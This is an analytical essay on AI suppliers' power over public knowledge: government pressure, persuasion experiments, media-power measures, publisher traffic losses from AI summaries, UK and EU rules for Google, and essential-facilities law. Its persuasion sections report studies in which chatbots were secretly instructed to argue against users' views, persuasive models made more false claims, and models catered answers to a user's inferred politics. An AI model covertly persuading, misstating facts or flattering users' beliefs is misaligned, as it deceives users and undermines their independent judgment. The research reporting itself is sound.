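Governments can press suppliers to use any of these controls. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and for the model to refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer, so a developer can't comply by making it avoid politics altogether.

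A July 2025 executive order told US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A supplier that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company that sells one model to everyone may find it easiest to adjust that model for everyone. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

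The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, by the economist Andrea Prat, explains why a government can pressure a few suppliers more easily than many. Suppose a politician wants to suppress a damaging story that $n$ news outlets could publish. Each outlet could earn $S$ from the scoop if all the others stayed silent, so the politician has to offer each one at least $S$, or $nS$ in total. If $S$ is $10 million and the politician has $50 million worth of favours to hand out, the politician can silence five outlets but not six.

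Records from Peru under Alberto Fujimori show that his security chief paid most of the country's television networks and newspapers for favourable coverage. Prat reports that in countries where the five largest newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, the most senior elected official stays in power for about five years on average, compared with more than ten where their share is higher. The direction of cause is uncertain, because long-serving leaders can also help friendly owners buy up the press.

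The model describes favours and private threats better than it describes laws, since a law can bind ten suppliers with little more effort than three. Having more suppliers still helps if some are abroad or release open-weight models, which a government can't easily recall.

Governments can also influence answers through what they publish. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* found that, among outlets that don't publish mainly for English speakers, all the AI systems tested cited state-controlled media less than its share of web traffic would predict. But a preference for state media appeared when the researchers changed the language of the prompt, so tests in English can miss it.

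### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models. In most conversations, the model was instructed to change the person's mind on a political issue. These persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

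The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't increase its effect.

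Post-training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI alone decided what changed between the two. Others besides the leading suppliers can also gain this kind of power. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model pick the most convincing of 12 possible replies at each turn.

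Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots could also change people's support for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects were smallest in the United States. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a company hides persuasion in an assistant that people use for other things. They built a chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave some participants a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

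Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave another group one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation had an effect of 21 points. The open conversation had an advantage because participants answered immediately afterwards. If its effect faded as much in a month as the effects in the British experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain, still four times the effect of hidden persuasion.

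Hidden persuasion was weak partly because opportunities were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Those who did see its arguments shifted their views by about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a full discussion. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing.

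This is good evidence against the fear that a company can change its users' politics by slipping in a few remarks, but weaker evidence about slanted answers to questions that users raise themselves, such as those about a tax proposal or a vaccine. A smaller test in the same project comes closer to that case. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to be positive about it or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden remarks, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

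People who adopt a slanted view may also pass it on. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measured the slant in Grok's explanations of X posts about abortion and simulated a network in which 60% of users rely on AI. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the initial bias. That figure depends on how stubborn the simulated users are, and nobody has measured such an effect in a real population. A supplier also doesn't necessarily choose, or even know, which way its system leans. Grok's slant was in favour of abortion, which most people wouldn't expect from a company owned by a prominent supporter of Trump.

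### Measuring power over an electorate

A news supplier's revenue is a poor measure of its political influence, because a free service can reach millions of voters and an expensive one can sell mostly entertainment. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased. The paper's index is based on a source's share of each voter's attention, which is 1 for a voter who follows only that source, 1/2 for a voter who follows that source and one other, and so on. The source's overall share, $a$, is the average across all voters.

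Suppose candidate B would win a share $s$ of the vote under unbiased reporting. A source with attention share $a$ now backs candidate A, and in the worst case a fraction $a$ of B's voters switch. B is left with $(1-a)s$. The source can force a tie if this equals one half, which gives $s = 1/(2(1-a))$. The lead that it can wipe out is the difference between B's original share and A's:

$$\pi = s-(1-s) = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

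Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, give an example with six sources, each of which reaches a third of voters. One is a television channel whose viewers follow no other source, so its attention share is 1/3 and its power is 1/2, enough to turn a 75–25 defeat into a tie. A newspaper reaches just as many people, but its readers also follow two websites, so its attention share is 1/9 and its power is 1/8.

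Recent UK data allow a rough calculation. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) covers news that people came across during the past month, including by chance. In that survey, 21% of adults had used AI for news, 13% had used ChatGPT, and 80% had seen BBC news, according to Legal Daily's *英调查称约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻* (2026). Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news* (2026) reports an average of about 12 sources. If each source gets an equal share of a person's attention, the results are as follows.

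| Case | Attention share (%) | Lead it could wipe out (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, one of 12 sources for 13% of adults | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All AI services together, one of 12 sources for 21% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| BBC, one of 12 sources for 80% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| ChatGPT, if those 13% used nothing else | 13 | 14.9 |
| Hypothetical assistant with half the attention of 60% of adults | 30 | 42.9 |

The comparison between ChatGPT and the BBC is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Kennedy and Prat gave the BBC an attention share of 34% in 2017, but their survey asked about the past week and they combined sources with the same owner. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) also found that the use of chatbots for news had not grown over the previous year in the UK, the United States, France or Germany. For now, AI suppliers have little power over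 voters by this measure, but that power would grow quickly if people dropped their other sources.

The index is an upper bound, because it assumes that voters don't recognise bias or correct for it. If only a share $\nu$ of them are this naive, power falls to $\nu a/(1-\nu a)$. With $\nu$ at 25%, the hypothetical assistant could wipe out a lead of 8 points instead of 43.

The persuasion experiments allow another estimate. Their participants kept using their other sources, so the measured effect should be multiplied by the share of voters an assistant reaches, not by its share of their attention. Suppose an assistant reaches 60% of voters. If it converted 1% of a candidate's opponents among them, as eight weeks of hidden remarks did with opponents of basic income, it could erase a rival's lead of 0.6 points. If it converted 21%, as the open conversation did, it could erase a lead of about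 14 points. Opinions about a candidate are usually harder to change than opinions about basic income, so both figures are probably too high for a national election.

The calculation can also combine sources under common control. If Google wanted to influence voters, it could use both Gemini and its search summaries, so their attention shares should be added together. The index does not capture how assistants repackage other people's reporting. When ChatGPT summarises a Guardian article, the newspaper influences which facts are reported, and OpenAI influences which of those facts the user sees.

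### When competition reduces bias

Some bias exists because an owner, advertiser or government wants it. Competition tends to reduce this kind, because an outlet that suppresses a story risks losing readers to one that prints it. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* found that newspapers protected their car advertisers less when they faced more competition for readers from other newspapers.

Other bias comes from audiences who like to have their beliefs confirmed. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer (2005) modelled it as follows. The truth is $d$, a reader believes $b$, and an outlet reports $d+s$, where $s$ is the slant. The reader dislikes slant with weight $\chi$ and disagreement with weight $\varphi$, so the total dissatisfaction is

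$$\chi s^2 + \varphi(d+s-b)^2$$

The slant that pleases this reader most is therefore

$$s = \frac{\varphi}{\chi+\varphi}\,(b-d)$$

If a reader gives equal weight to the truth and to what they already believe, their ideal report lies halfway between the two. A monopoly outlet aims at the middle of the audience. Two competing outlets move to opposite sides and slant their reports even more than their most partisan readers would like, because outlets that differ more compete less on price. A reader who follows both can still work out roughly what happened.

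In a model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2006), news outlets may slant their reports toward readers' beliefs even when readers want only the truth. Readers who can't check a report judge its quality partly by whether it fits what they already believe, so an outlet can improve its reputation by telling them what they expect. This incentive is weaker when the facts come out soon afterwards, which competition makes more likely. This suggests that competition will improve answers about a company's share listing more than answers about whether a tax cut caused a recession.

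Cable news shows how much catering to an audience can matter. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) warn of a feedback loop in which partisans choose slanted news that makes them more partisan. Using the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable system, they estimated that an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share among those viewers by 0.3 points. Competition for attention also affects which subjects get covered. Aakaash Rao and Shakked Noy found that cable channels attract people away from entertainment when they cover the culture war and lose viewers when they cover economics (discussed in Grossmann 2025, *How media incentives stoked the culture war*).

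An AI system can give each user a different answer, whereas a newspaper prints one version for all its readers. In tests of six models, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that signs of a conservative user reduced the share of answers closer to Democrats' views by 28–62 percentage points. Signs of a progressive user had only a small effect, perhaps because the models already leaned that way. So a single supplier can cater to both sides. Its users can't correct for the slant as easily as people who read two rival newspapers, because a second assistant may cater to the same beliefs.

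### Whether slanting costs a supplier its users

Velez and colleagues point out that a company caught manipulating its users can lose them. In their study, participants who got the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as the other participants. However, the researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the message counts don't show how much people would have used the chatbot without pay.

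The cost to a supplier depends on how many users notice the slant and how many of those leave. Suppose it has 100 million users, each worth $10 a year. If 10% notice and a fifth of those switch, it loses 2 million users and $20 million a year. An owner with strong political views might consider that cheap, and so might a company that wants a large government contract. The share who notice and the share who then leave could also be lower. Users who like the slant have no reason to leave, and few users left Bing when researchers secretly reversed the order of its results. The Reuters Institute also found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 17% of other people.

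The objection is strongest for blatant cases. xAI reversed each of its 2025 changes to Grok soon after the change became public, and a company with mainly business customers would probably have acted even faster. The objection is weakest for omissions that users are unlikely to notice, such as a source that disappears from the citations.

Most users don't have to detect a slant themselves if someone else detects it and tells them. In an experiment with US adults, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when participants received a short warning that it leaned towards the party they opposed. Such warnings could protect people who never switch suppliers, but they can also be false. A politician who calls an accurate system biased may persuade supporters to ignore its corrections, so the protection depends on whether people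 can tell a well-founded warning from a partisan one.

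## How AI answers affect the publishers and reference sites used to check them

To check an AI answer, people need sources that the AI supplier didn't write, such as a news report, a Wikipedia article or a programmer's tested solution. For about two decades, search engines helped fund such pages. Publishers let search engines copy their pages into an index for free, and the search engines sent them visitors. As Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen explain in ProMarket, those visitors could bring advertising revenue, subscriptions, data about readers and name recognition. Wikipedia, which carries no advertising, gained readers, some of whom became editors or donors.

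An AI answer uses pages from publishers and reference sites but often leaves the user with no reason to visit them. Publishers also feared that news aggregators would reduce their traffic, but that fear turned out to be mostly wrong. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, note that Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News became unavailable in Spain, because people had been using it to find articles. AI answers differ from a list of headlines because a good summary can replace an article instead of making people want to read it.

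### Lost visits

The strongest evidence is a randomised experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). It recruited 1,065 US desktop Chrome users, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a random 36%, the extension removed AI Overviews, Google's summaries above the search results, and moved the links up to fill the gap. Another 36% saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the rest to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.

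Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid results, compared with 0.61 for people whose summaries the extension had hidden, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. A revision in June put the figure at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. If those searches also averaged 0.61 clicks, the summaries cut clicks across all searches by about 16%.

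In the experiment reported in Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, people who had AI summaries did not search more, and those who clicked through spent no longer on the sites they reached. These results do not support Google's claims that summaries encourage people to search more and send publishers more useful visits. Users were also just as satisfied with search when they had no summaries. The participants were active desktop users from a paid survey platform, and people on phones may behave differently. The AI Mode results suggest an even larger loss of clicks, but many people dropped out of that group.

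Browsing records had already linked AI summaries to fewer clicks, and *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) finds that the association remains after adjusting for the kinds of query that tend to produce summaries. It also finds that people click a source cited in the summary on only about 1% of visits. Citations let people check an answer, but people rarely use them.

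Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured the effect on Wikipedia by comparing languages. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of US search in May 2024, but did not do so in Germany or France during the period they studied, which ended that December. They matched about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles. Search engines sent each English article an average of 4,222 visits a month before the change and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. But visits to the German versions also fell, from 624.45 to 556.75, or by 10.8%. The relative fall in English visits was

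$$1-\frac{3559/4222}{556.75/624.45}\approx 5.45\%$$

A simple before-and-after comparison would have given an estimate almost three times as large for the effect of AI summaries. The French comparison gives a fall of 4.82%, and the German and French comparisons together imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. The effect on searches that showed a summary was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries on only some searches. These estimates assume that English and German visits would have moved in parallel without the summaries. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5%, so the estimate depends quite a lot on the choice of language.

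The effect of AI is harder to separate from other trends at news sites. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, examined traffic to 30 newspaper sites. Before May 2024, direct visits fell moderately while visits from search held steady. Both fell after Google introduced AI Overviews in May and changed its ranking system in August. The ranking change could account for some of the lost search visits. The fall in direct visits probably has other causes too, because people who type in a newspaper's address don't see Google's summary.

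According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Such cases attract attention because they are extreme, and travel tips are probably easier to replace than an investigation or a live report. Zhao and Berman found no sign that newspapers were cutting editorial hiring more than other hiring, so the loss of visits had not yet obviously reduced journalism in their data.

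### Lost contributions

Sites that rely on volunteers may lose contributors when they lose visitors. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. Activity on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, so this comparison is more informative than the raw numbers.

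Experienced and inexperienced users cut back on posting by similar amounts, and the average quality of posts didn't change significantly, so ChatGPT was displacing more than beginners' repetitive questions. When a programmer solves a problem in a private chat, there is no public answer for others to find, correct or compare with their own assistant's response.

The evidence on Wikipedia editing is weaker. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), which found that after ChatGPT's launch, popular new articles lost more readers if they resembled ChatGPT's output, but found only weak evidence that people edited them less. An older natural experiment suggests that losing readers could eventually reduce editing. When the Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, contributors outside mainland China could still edit it but lost much of their audience,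 and Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011) found that their contributions fell by 42.8% on average. A 5% loss of search visits is a much smaller shock, so editing may fall very little.

Reddit has done better. Research cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that its communities had more comments and more commenters after AI Overviews appeared. Google's summaries cite Reddit unusually often, and people also go there for conversation, which a summary doesn't replace.

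### AI-written pages as sources

AI-written pages can partly fill the gap left by human contributors, but they are poor sources for checking AI answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four AI answer systems 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected 26,266 cited pages and extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of those 19,154 pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

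The true share of AI-written pages among the citations may be higher. The researchers also tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, and it did not flag 31.4% of them as AI-generated. If Pangram missed the same share of AI-written pages among the citations, and never mistook human writing for AI, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because some of the 105 articles may have had human authors.

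An AI-written page can be accurate, and a person may have checked it carefully. But if it repeats a model's mistake, an assistant that cites it appears to have outside support for an error that came from the same kind of system. Assistants can't easily avoid AI-written pages by blocking a few bad sites, since 97% of these pages came from outside the 25 most-cited web domains.

Publishers' efforts to protect their work could make AI answers worse. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) reports that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. In the paper's economic model, AI answers reduce the visits that fund content. Good publishers have other ways to earn money, such as subscriptions, so they are the first to block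 crawlers. The pages still open to crawlers are then worse on average, which lowers the quality of the answers based on them.

Blocking AI crawlers can both harm and help epistemic independence. It deprives AI systems of good material, which can make their answers less accurate, but if it keeps readers coming to a newspaper, it helps preserve a source that AI companies don't control. It is doubtful that blocking does keep readers. Zhao and Berman found that about three-quarters of leading news publishers blocked AI crawlers, and that weekly visits to large publishers fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. They suggest visits fell because readers saw the publishers' names less often in AI answers. But the drop is surprisingly large given how few visitors chatbots sent to publishers at the time, and some publishers may have chosen to block when they already expected traffic to fall.

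### One crawler for search and AI

A publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers and still appear in Google's search results. Blocking Google's main crawler, Googlebot, is riskier because it collects pages for both search and AI Overviews. Google has offered a separate control, Google-Extended, since 2023, but it covers uses outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. Publishers that wanted to keep their work out of AI Overviews had to give up the short text extracts under their search links or leave the search results.

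Suppose a news site gets 600,000 visits a month from Google and earns 2 cents per visit, which is within the range Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give for advertising. AI summaries then reduce those visits by a quarter. The table shows the site's options.

| Publisher's choice | Monthly visits from Google | Monthly revenue from them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept AI use | 450,000 | $9,000 |
| Refuse by blocking the shared crawler | 0 | $0 |
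| Use a separate opt-out while competing sites stay in | 445,000 | $8,900 |
| Use a separate opt-out together with all competing sites | 600,000 | $12,000 |

When Google uses the same crawler for search and AI answers, a site that refuses AI use also loses its search visits. A site with 600,000 search visits does better by accepting AI use even if summaries take away 90% of them, since it keeps 60,000 instead of none. Google therefore has no need to pay the site. Competition lawyers call this tying, which means requiring a customer to accept one service in order to get another. Here, the publisher must supply content for AI answers in order to appear in search.

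Letting sites opt out of AI use separately from search removes the threat of losing search traffic, but it may not bring back the visits they lost to AI summaries. If only one site opts out, Google can write the same summary from its competitors' pages. The site still loses visits to the summary, and it also loses the few that came from being cited, which I assume to be 5,000. So it would allow AI use without payment. If all the competing sites opt out together, Google can't write an adequate summary, and each site regains $3,000 a month. Each would then need to be paid at least that much to let Google use its content again.

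These numbers are for a site with close substitutes. A newspaper that breaks an important story has more power on its own, at least until other sites rewrite the story. The newspaper would benefit from being able to withhold individual pages, because it could keep its exclusive reporting out of AI answers while still offering its weather forecasts and television listings.

### The UK's requirements for Google

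The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in breaking this tie. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on June 3, orders Google to let publishers withhold content collected for search from its generative AI. Publishers can refuse its use as a source for AI answers or for training models, including fine-tuning. Google may not punish them by ranking them lower or displaying their ordinary search results less favourably. It also may not pay another company to collect withheld pages.

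Most of these duties were due to take effect on December 3, 2026. Google has until March 3, 2027 to offer controls for individual pages, which it said would take longer to build. It must also clearly and accurately attribute publishers' content in its AI features, and tell publishers how often that content appears there and how often people click on it. The CMA's companion *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires objective and non-discriminatory criteria for ranking search results, including in AI features.

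Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, arguing that this would give them more useful data and make it easier to see whether Google was respecting their choices. The CMA thought that separate crawlers would work about as well as the new controls but cost much more. Google would have to crawl much of the web twice, and small extra costs for each website would add up across millions of sites. The CMA also pointed out that separate crawlers wouldn't stop Google from passing pages between its own systems, so someone would have to inspect those systems either way.

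The order leaves some gaps. Google doesn't have to remove content that its models have already been trained on, and it may still use withheld pages that appear in open datasets. Publishers can't choose to appear in AI Overviews but not AI Mode. Google will report to the CMA on its compliance every six months for the first year, but the CMA decided not to require an independent audit at the start.

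Google objected that the rules could restrict it more than its AI rivals. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argued that Google would need publishers' effective consent to use their content, while other developers would only have to follow copyright law. The CMA replied that its rules address Google's power in search. This seems reasonable to me, because publishers can refuse another AI company without disappearing from the search engine that most people use. But many AI developers also collect pages without permission, and these rules don't stop them.

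Some respondents to the CMA's consultation warned that publishers may feel unable to opt out because AI Overviews are so prominent. The CMA still expects the controls to improve publishers' bargaining position. It has put off rules on payment, but says it will bring forward further measures if publishers aren't getting a fair exchange of value. My example suggests that such measures may be necessary, since the right to opt out does little for a publisher with many substitutes unless others opt out too.

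### The EU investigation

The European Commission is examining the same conduct but hasn't yet ordered any changes. It opened a formal investigation in December 2025. According to *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, Google may be distorting competition by imposing unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, or by giving itself privileged access to their content. Privileged access would also harm rival AI developers, who might have to pay for material that Google gets through its search engine.

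Google announced its own opt-out on the day of the CMA's order and plans to offer it worldwide. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use it and what would influence their decision. Their answers could determine the outcome of the case, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). If most publishers say they would be afraid to use it, the Commission will have good reason to demand more than an opt-out setting.

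Five French publisher organisations have since added to the case with a complaint announced on October 29, three months after Google launched AI Overviews in France (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). They say they have collected evidence from publishers, but their public statement gives no traffic figures. The investigation was still open at the end of October and could end with binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

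### Licences and collective bargaining

Some publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their work. In 2024, News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI that the *Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay *The New York Times* a reported $20–25 million a year. These deals replace some of the revenue publishers used to earn from visits to their sites, and can give AI systems better sources.

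Licensing deals favour the largest AI companies and the largest publishers. Suppose licences for a good selection of news cost an AI company $50 million a year. A company with a billion users pays 5 cents per user, while one with 10 million users pays $5. The licences are a fixed cost, like training a model, so they reduce the number of AI suppliers that can survive. An exclusive licence would do more damage, because rivals couldn't buy the content at any price.

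Licensing favours large publishers because negotiation takes time and lawyers. An AI company can get thousands of articles a day from one contract with a big newspaper group, but would need hundreds of contracts to get as many from local papers. Small publishers may therefore lose visits without being paid. A licence may also affect whose reporting people see. IPPR found that ChatGPT cited the Guardian, which had a deal with OpenAI, in most of its answers about news.

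Collective bargaining could help small publishers, since an AI company could deal with hundreds of them in one negotiation and would find it harder to replace them all. But it is normally illegal for competitors to agree on prices, so governments have had to create exceptions. Under Australia's 2021 bargaining code, news publishers could negotiate together, and any platform the government designated could be forced into arbitration. Google and Facebook avoided designation by signing deals, mostly with individual companies. Facebook refused a deal with The Conversation, a non-profit site where academics write about their research.

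In 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year into a fund for news organisations in Canada. The fund divides most of the money according to how many journalists each organisation employs. Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed news from its services in Canada instead of paying. An AI company could also avoid paying by using only free sources. This would be harder if its users cared about current news, but much easier if they didn't notice the change.

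France has relied on both copyright and competition law. EU law gives press publishers a right to control some online uses of their articles, and the French competition authority ordered Google in 2020 to negotiate with them over payment. In 2024 it fined Google €250 million, partly because Google had used publishers' content for its chatbot without telling them. In August 2026, after a July ruling against Meta, a French press association asked the authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). As of late 2026, neither the UK's rules nor the EU investigation has given publishers a general right to payment for AI answers, and most licensing still depends on private deals.

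How AI companies pay publishers may matter as much as the total. A collective licence could charge a small amount for each answer that uses members' work, instead of a large annual fee. At a tenth of a cent per answer, a new company that produced 10 million such answers a year would pay $10,000, and a leader that produced 50 billion would pay $50 million. The new company could use the same sources as the leader without the leader's revenue. But dividing the money only by citation count would reward sites for attracting AI citations, including sites that publish AI-written pages in bulk. Paying partly for original reporting, as Canada's fund does by counting journalists, would do more to keep independent sources operating.

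## Whether AI systems meet the legal test for an essential facility

Publishers that act together can bargain with Google because it needs their pages, but an AI developer that wants to use Google's web index or click records usually has nothing Google needs. The developer might instead ask a court to order access, arguing that the asset is an essential facility, meaning something that rivals need to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate. Courts in the United States and the European Union have issued such orders, but only rarely, because both jurisdictions normally let even a monopolist decide whom it deals with.

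### The US test

Trains could once cross the Mississippi at St. Louis by either of two bridges or on a ferry, each with its own connecting tracks. A company set up in 1889 by the financier Jay Gould and several railroads gained control of all three. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this combination illegally restrained trade. The owners had already promised other railroads equal terms, but the Court found this insufficient because those railroads had no way to enforce the promise. The government had asked for a break-up, but the Court instead ordered the owners to admit other railroads on equal terms and threatened a break-up if they didn't.

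The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns decided to run their own local networks, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that this was illegal monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

Neither decision used the term "essential facility". According to Guggenberger (2021), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*, a US court first relied on the doctrine by name in 1977, in a dispute over whether a new football team could use a stadium in Washington. The best-known version of the test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals court ruling. MCI was building long-distance telephone lines and needed to connect them to AT&T's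 local networks to reach customers. The ruling's four elements amount to these questions:

1. Does a monopolist control the facility?
2. Are competitors unable, practically or reasonably, to duplicate it?
3. Has the monopolist denied a competitor the use of it?
4. Could the monopolist feasibly provide it?

A later ruling by the same court made room under the fourth question for any legitimate business reason to refuse.

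MCI won access to the local networks, which MCI's president had testified would be physically impossible to duplicate. It also wanted to use AT&T's lines between cities that its own network didn't yet reach, but it lost that claim because its main business was building such lines. The court saw no good explanation of why a company building its own network should be entitled to use its competitor's in the meantime.

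The U.S. Supreme Court made essential-facilities claims much harder to win in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to rent parts of its local telephone network to rivals, and regulators had penalised it for leaving many of their orders unfilled. A law firm that bought phone service from one of those rivals sued under the Sherman Act and lost. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the court had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it here, since it serves no purpose where access already exists.

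Scalia also distinguished the case from earlier ones that plaintiffs had won. Otter Tail had refused some customers a service that it sold to others. In a 1985 case, the owner of three ski mountains in Aspen had ended a joint ticket with its smaller rival after years of cooperation, and then wouldn't sell the rival tickets even at the full retail price. This suggested that it was giving up profitable sales in order to weaken a competitor. Verizon, in contrast, had never offered the disputed parts of its network to anyone until the law forced it to. A US court today would therefore probably add two questions:

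5. Did the company already sell the same thing to others, or stop supplying a rival that it had supplied voluntarily?
6. Is there no regulator with effective power to order access?

Guggenberger thinks *Trinko* has in practice barred essential-facilities claims, although it formally overruled nothing.

### The two EU tests

EU competition law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and a refusal to supply can be an abuse. In the *Magill* case, broadcasters in Ireland and the UK refused to let a publisher combine their programme listings in one weekly television guide. The EU's highest court ruled against them in 1995 because of "exceptional circumstances". The publisher couldn't make the guide without the listings, viewers wanted it, nobody else offered one, and the broadcasters had no good reason to refuse.

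Three years later, in *Bronner*, the court set a strict limit. The publisher of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of daily circulation, wanted to use a much larger rival's home-delivery network. The court pointed out that the publisher could sell through shops and kiosks or by post, even if these were less convenient. It was also not enough that *Der Standard* was too small to pay for its own network. The publisher would have had to show that even a publisher with a circulation like its rival's could not afford to build a second network.

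A further condition applies to intellectual property. IMS Health had divided Germany into 1,860 areas for reporting medicine sales, and refused to license this map to a competitor. In 2004 the court held that such a refusal is an abuse only if it also blocks a new product that customers might want. In 2007 a lower EU court applied these conditions somewhat less strictly in a case against Microsoft, which had withheld information that rival server software needed to work with Windows. Competition authorities now had to show only that a refusal would eliminate effective competition, not that it would eliminate every competitor.

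*A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine* lists three basic *Bronner* conditions. With the additions from the later cases, a court asks of a dominant company:

1. Is the facility indispensable to the applicant's business in another market, with no substitute, even a less convenient one?
2. Would a refusal probably eliminate all effective competition from the applicant there?
3. Does the company lack an objective justification?
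4. If the facility is intellectual property, would the refusal keep a new product from customers?

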